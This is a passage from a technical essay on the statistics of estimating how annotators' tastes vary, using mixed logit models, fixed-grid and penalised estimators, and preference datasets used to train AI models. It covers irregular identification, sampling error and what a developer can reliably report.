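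| Difference in length (z) | Smooth population | Clustered population | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.02% | 20 million |
| 2 | 50% | 50.6% | 27,000 |
| 4 | 50% | 52.9% | 1,200 |

As in the log-normal example, the effects of clusters and gaps on choice probabilities nearly cancel when the logistic curve rises over a range of β that is wide compared with the distance between clusters. The curve rises four times as fast in β at z = 4 as at z = 1, so larger feature differences reveal finer detail in F.

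We can calculate how much detail survives if everyone also has a coefficient of 1 on accuracy. Let one response be longer by one unit and less accurate by a. As a grows, the share that prefers the longer response falls at a rate equal to the density of tastes at a, blurred by the logistic density. The blurring multiplies the height of a wave of length L in the density by

(2π²/L) / sinh(2π²/L)

This factor is 7% for L = 4, 0.1% for L = 2 and about one ten-millionth for L = 1. Recovering the density requires dividing by it, which multiplies the sampling error by 14, 980 and 9.5 million respectively.

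The constructive proof computes moments from derivatives at zero, which also magnifies sampling error. Suppose people in population B, where 80% have a coefficient of 2 and 20% have −3, choose among two responses and an outside option. The developer varies one response's length around zero in steps of 0.2, assigns equal numbers of people to each menu, and estimates the derivatives from differences between the shares. To get a standard error of 10%, the developer needs about 45,000 people for the average coefficient, 1.8 million for the average square and 240 million for the average fourth power. Halving the step would multiply the last figure by 256. A wider step requires fewer people but adds bias, and even at 0.2 the estimate of the fourth derivative is about 13% too small.

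### Regular and irregular identification

The moment method is only one way to estimate F, so a better method might avoid these numbers. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (Escanciano, 2018) draws a distinction that applies to all methods: an identified quantity is regularly identified if its Fisher information is positive and irregularly identified if it is zero. Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of the data responds when the quantity changes. When it is zero, no regular estimator's error can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the usual root-n rate, at which four times as many people halve the error. An estimator is regular if its sampling error behaves the same way under changes in the truth that are too small to detect from the data.

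Escanciano (2020), in *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity*, proves that the distribution function and the quantiles of F are irregular in the mixed logit. This result applies to two of the numbers a developer would most like to know, since the share of people who dislike length is a value of the distribution function and the median taste is a quantile.

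To see why, write the quantity as an average E[r(β)]. For the share with coefficients up to c, r(β) is 1 when β ≤ c and 0 otherwise. Regular identification requires a function s(y, x) of a person's choice y and menu x, with mean zero and finite variance, such that

r(β) − E[r(β)] = E[s(y, x) | β]

for every β. The left side is the influence function, which describes how the quantity responds when people with coefficient β become slightly more common. The right side equals

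Σⱼ ∫ P(j | x, β) s(j, x) dν(x)

where ν is the distribution of menus. Each logit probability changes continuously with β and never exceeds 1, so this average is continuous in β too. But r jumps at c, so no such s exists. The influence function of a quantile also jumps, at the quantile itself. Rankings and linked answers don't remove the problem, because their probabilities are continuous in β as well, as long as each person gives a fixed number of answers.

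Assuming a normal distribution, or a fixed list of possible types, restores regularity, but the estimates are generally wrong if the assumption is false. Assuming a finite number of types with unknown coefficients, as EM-DPO does, may not restore it. Escanciano takes the known convergence rates for such models as a sign that their distribution functions are generally irregular.

Some quantities satisfy the condition easily. The share that picks the longer answer, averaged over the menus in the data, is regular because s can be the choice, coded as 0 or 1, minus its mean. If the developer plans to show the same menus in different proportions, weighting each choice by the ratio of its menu's new frequency to the old one gives the new average share. With linked answers, the rate at which people repeat their own verdict is regular for the same reason.

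The average coefficient is a borderline case. Its r(β) = β is smooth, which is necessary but not sufficient. When features are bounded, the right side of the condition is a bounded analytic function of β on the whole real line. If it equaled β on any interval, it would equal β everywhere, which is impossible because β is unbounded. So if F is unrestricted, no s satisfies the condition exactly. However, a combination of logit curves can closely approximate a straight line over the plausible range of β. It can't do this for a jump, so we can expect much better estimates of averages than of the distribution function.

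### The fixed-grid estimator

The best-known estimator that doesn't assume a shape for F goes back to Bajari, Fox and Ryan (2007), who noticed that choice probabilities are linear in the shares of the types. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *A simple estimator for the distribution of random coefficients*, develop the method as follows:

1. Choose a grid of possible coefficient vectors β₁, …, β_R.
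2. For each menu in the data, compute the logit probability that each of these types would pick each option.
3. Regress the observed choices, coded as 0 or 1, on these probabilities by least squares, with weights that are non-negative and add up to one.

The weight on βᵣ is the estimated share of that type. Estimating the weights is a convex problem, so standard software finds the best fit, whereas EM-DPO can get stuck at a worse one. The researcher has to know roughly where the coefficients lie to choose the grid. Fox and colleagues suggest centring it on the estimates from an ordinary logit and comparing candidate grids by how well they predict held-out choices.

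Consider again population B with two responses and an outside option, and let the grid be −3, 0 and 2. The developer observes two menus, in which the first response has length 1 or −1 and the second has length 0. (Lengths are relative to the outside option, so −1 means one unit shorter.)

| Length of first response | Type −3 picks it | Type 0 picks it | Type 2 picks it | Share in population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
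| 1 | 2.4% | 33.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| −1 | 90.9% | 33.3% | 6.3% | 23.3% |

With exact shares, the only weights that fit are 20%, 0% and 80%. If the sample shares were 61% and 25%, the fitted weights would be 21%, 4% and 75%. If they were 66% and 21%, an unrestricted fit would give the indifferent type a weight of −2%. Requiring nonnegative weights sets that weight to zero, and the best fit then gives the other two types 17% and 83%.

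A finer grid makes the weights less stable. If we replace the middle type with one whose coefficient is 1.5, the new type picks the first response 69.1% and 10.0% of the time, close to the figures for type 2. An error of one percentage point in the first share then moves the middle weight by 16 points, compared with 5 on the original grid. With 1,000 people on each menu, the error in the first share alone would give the middle weight a standard error of about 24 points before we impose the restrictions.

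### How large the errors are

Fox and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices among ten products and an outside option. Each product had two features, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.5, and each person chose once. The true F was a mixture of two, four or six normal distributions. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated distribution function over 50 simulated samples. An error of 0.05 means five percentage points.

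| True distribution | 36 grid points, 2,000 people | 36 points, 10,000 people | 81 points, 2,000 people | 81 points, 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two normals | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0.035 |
| Four normals | 0.069 | 0.041 | 0.10 | 0.094 |
| Six normals | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.072 | 0.067 |

Fox and colleagues call this performance excellent, even in relatively small samples. An error that shrinks at the root-n rate would fall by 55% as the sample grows from 2,000 to 10,000 people, but the errors with 81 points fall by only 6% to 34%. The smaller grid did at least as well in every case, which Fox and colleagues attribute to the grids not being nested. The errors are also averaged over values from −6 to 6 for each coefficient. This makes the method look more accurate than it is, because in 44% of that area at least one coefficient is below −3, where both the true and the estimated distribution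 functions are practically zero.

Escanciano ran a similar test with three products, an outside option and features between 0 and 1. With 500 grid points, raising the sample from 100 to 1,000 people reduced the error in the distribution function only from 0.19 to 0.13. In a variant that restricts the weights to a few main directions of variation, this error fell from 0.10 to 0.08. But the variant's error for the median of the first coefficient fell from 0.64 to 0.19, slightly faster than root-n. Escanciano describes all these results as consistent with rates much slower than root-n, but the median result isn't. The theorem doesn't rule out that result, because it concerns what happens as samples grow without limit and F stays unrestricted.

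Fox, Kim and Yang prove that the fixed-grid estimate converges to the true F in the weak topology, meaning that the average of any bounded, continuous function of β converges to its true value. A density plotted from the estimate may still not resemble the true one, because point masses on an ever finer grid can converge to a normal distribution in this sense. According to Escanciano, Fox, Kim and Yang's error bound has a bias term that shrinks as the grid gets finer and a variance term that grows as neighbouring types become harder to tell apart. He conjectures that the variance term grows exponentially, which would make the overall rate of convergence slow.

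### Penalties and confidence intervals

In the simulations with 81 grid points and 10,000 people, the estimator gave positive weight to only 9 to 17 points on average, although the true distributions were continuous. *Nonparametric Estimation of the Random Coefficients Model* (2019) notes that these sparse solutions can leave out points where people have coefficients and include points where nobody does. It proposes an elastic net, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Two neighbouring points with 10% of the weight each add half as much penalty as one point with 20%, so the estimate spreads weight over points that the data can't distinguish.

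The penalty also biases the estimate, and an ordinary confidence interval ignores this. Kong, Osterhaus and Pen (2026), in *From dense grids to valid inference*, widen the interval to allow for it. Let μ be the strength of the penalty and let s be √n times the bootstrap standard error. Their 95% interval for a quantity such as an average coefficient is

estimate ± (1.96 s/√n + √(2μ) s)

In the simulations, people from a population with two separate clusters of tastes choose among three options and an outside option. The table shows results for the average of the first coefficient, with a sample of 10,000 people. The error is the average absolute error as a percentage of the true value.

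| Method | Error | How often the 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated normal distribution | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| 289 grid points, no penalty | 6.1% | 82.9% |
| 289 grid points, penalty | 4.0% | 92.9% |
| 25 grid points, penalty | 6.2% | 73.0% |

With 1,000 people, the interval from the normal model contained the truth 66% of the time. Coverage fell with more data because the interval shrank around the wrong value. The fourth row shows that the wider interval doesn't account for a grid that is too coarse. Its coverage guarantee applies to the best approximation on the chosen grid, and to the true F only if that approximation is close enough.

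Kong and colleagues also applied the method to a 1987 survey in which 235 Dutch train travellers made 2,929 choices between two connections. The estimated average value of an hour saved was 9.36 euros with a log-normal distribution, 16.25 with the unpenalised grid and 25.77 with the penalised one. The grid allowed only negative coefficients on fare and travel time. This restriction matters because the analysis treated every choice as coming from a different person, and opposite tastes would otherwise cancel in unlinked pairwise choices. The grid also kept the fare coefficient at −0.1 or below. The value of time is calculated by dividing by this coefficient, so people who barely care about the fare have a large effect on the average, and the cut-off limits how large their values can be. A developer who measures tastes in units of accuracy would have the same problem with annotators who barely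 care about accuracy.

### How many coefficients the data can support

A grid with five values for each coefficient has 125 points for three coefficients, 3,125 for five and almost 10 million for ten. *A Sparse Grid Approach for the Nonparametric Estimation* (Osterhaus, 2024) reduces this growth by building F from smooth basis functions and leaving out most of those that capture fine detail in several coefficients at once. For five coefficients and 15 positions along each, the standard sparse construction keeps 351 of 759,375 functions. In an application to air-pollution regulation with five coefficients, the sparse method gave predictions similar to those of an earlier study that used 10,001 grid points. The reduction depends on F being smooth, and accuracy still declines slowly as the number of coefficients grows.

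Even simpler summaries become unmanageable with learned features. The 768 features of the smallest GPT-2 have 295,296 different second moments, more than the number of choices in Community Alignment. A developer could fit a normal distribution with unrestricted correlations to ten features, which have 55 second moments, but not to all 768. Fox and colleagues suggest letting only the most important coefficients vary, or assuming that some groups of coefficients are independent. The second option makes the regression non-linear, so finding the best fit is no longer guaranteed.

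The number of people limits precision, however many choices each person makes. Only 115 annotators made the comparisons in Anthropic's HH data. Even if we knew every annotator's coefficients exactly, an estimated share near 50% would have a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. The standard error would be 1.3 points with PRISM's 1,500 participants and 0.8 points with Community Alignment's 3,603.

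Several answers from each person reduce the blurring. The median Community Alignment annotator made 67 choices. If these were pairwise comparisons with z = 1, they would give an estimate of a coefficient near 1 with a standard error of about 0.28, precise enough to distinguish clusters 2 apart. With ten features, the same 67 choices would have to be used to estimate ten coefficients, and much of the blurring would return.

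### What to report

A plotted density shows the features of F that the data determine least well. Its peaks may come from the grid or the penalty rather than the annotators, but readers are likely to interpret them as groups of people. An estimated distribution is more useful for calculating quantities that the data determine better, such as average choice shares on planned menus, each with an interval that allows for the bias from any penalty.

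To estimate how many people dislike length, the developer can report the share who choose the shorter answer when the difference in length is large. This approximates the share with negative coefficients by replacing the jump at zero with a steep logistic curve. At z = 4 in the clustered population, 47.1% choose the shorter answer and 43.5% have negative coefficients. The gap comes from people with weak tastes and closes as z grows. For a sharper answer, the developer can report linear-programming bounds on the share with negative coefficients, widened to allow for sampling error.

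Held-out predictions are another option, but the held-out choices have to differ in kind from the training data. The smooth and clustered populations give almost the same predictions at z = 1, so random held-out comparisons of that size can't distinguish them. A much stronger test is to fit the model to small differences and predict the shares at z = 4. Another is to fit it to single answers and predict how often an annotator gives the same verdict twice.
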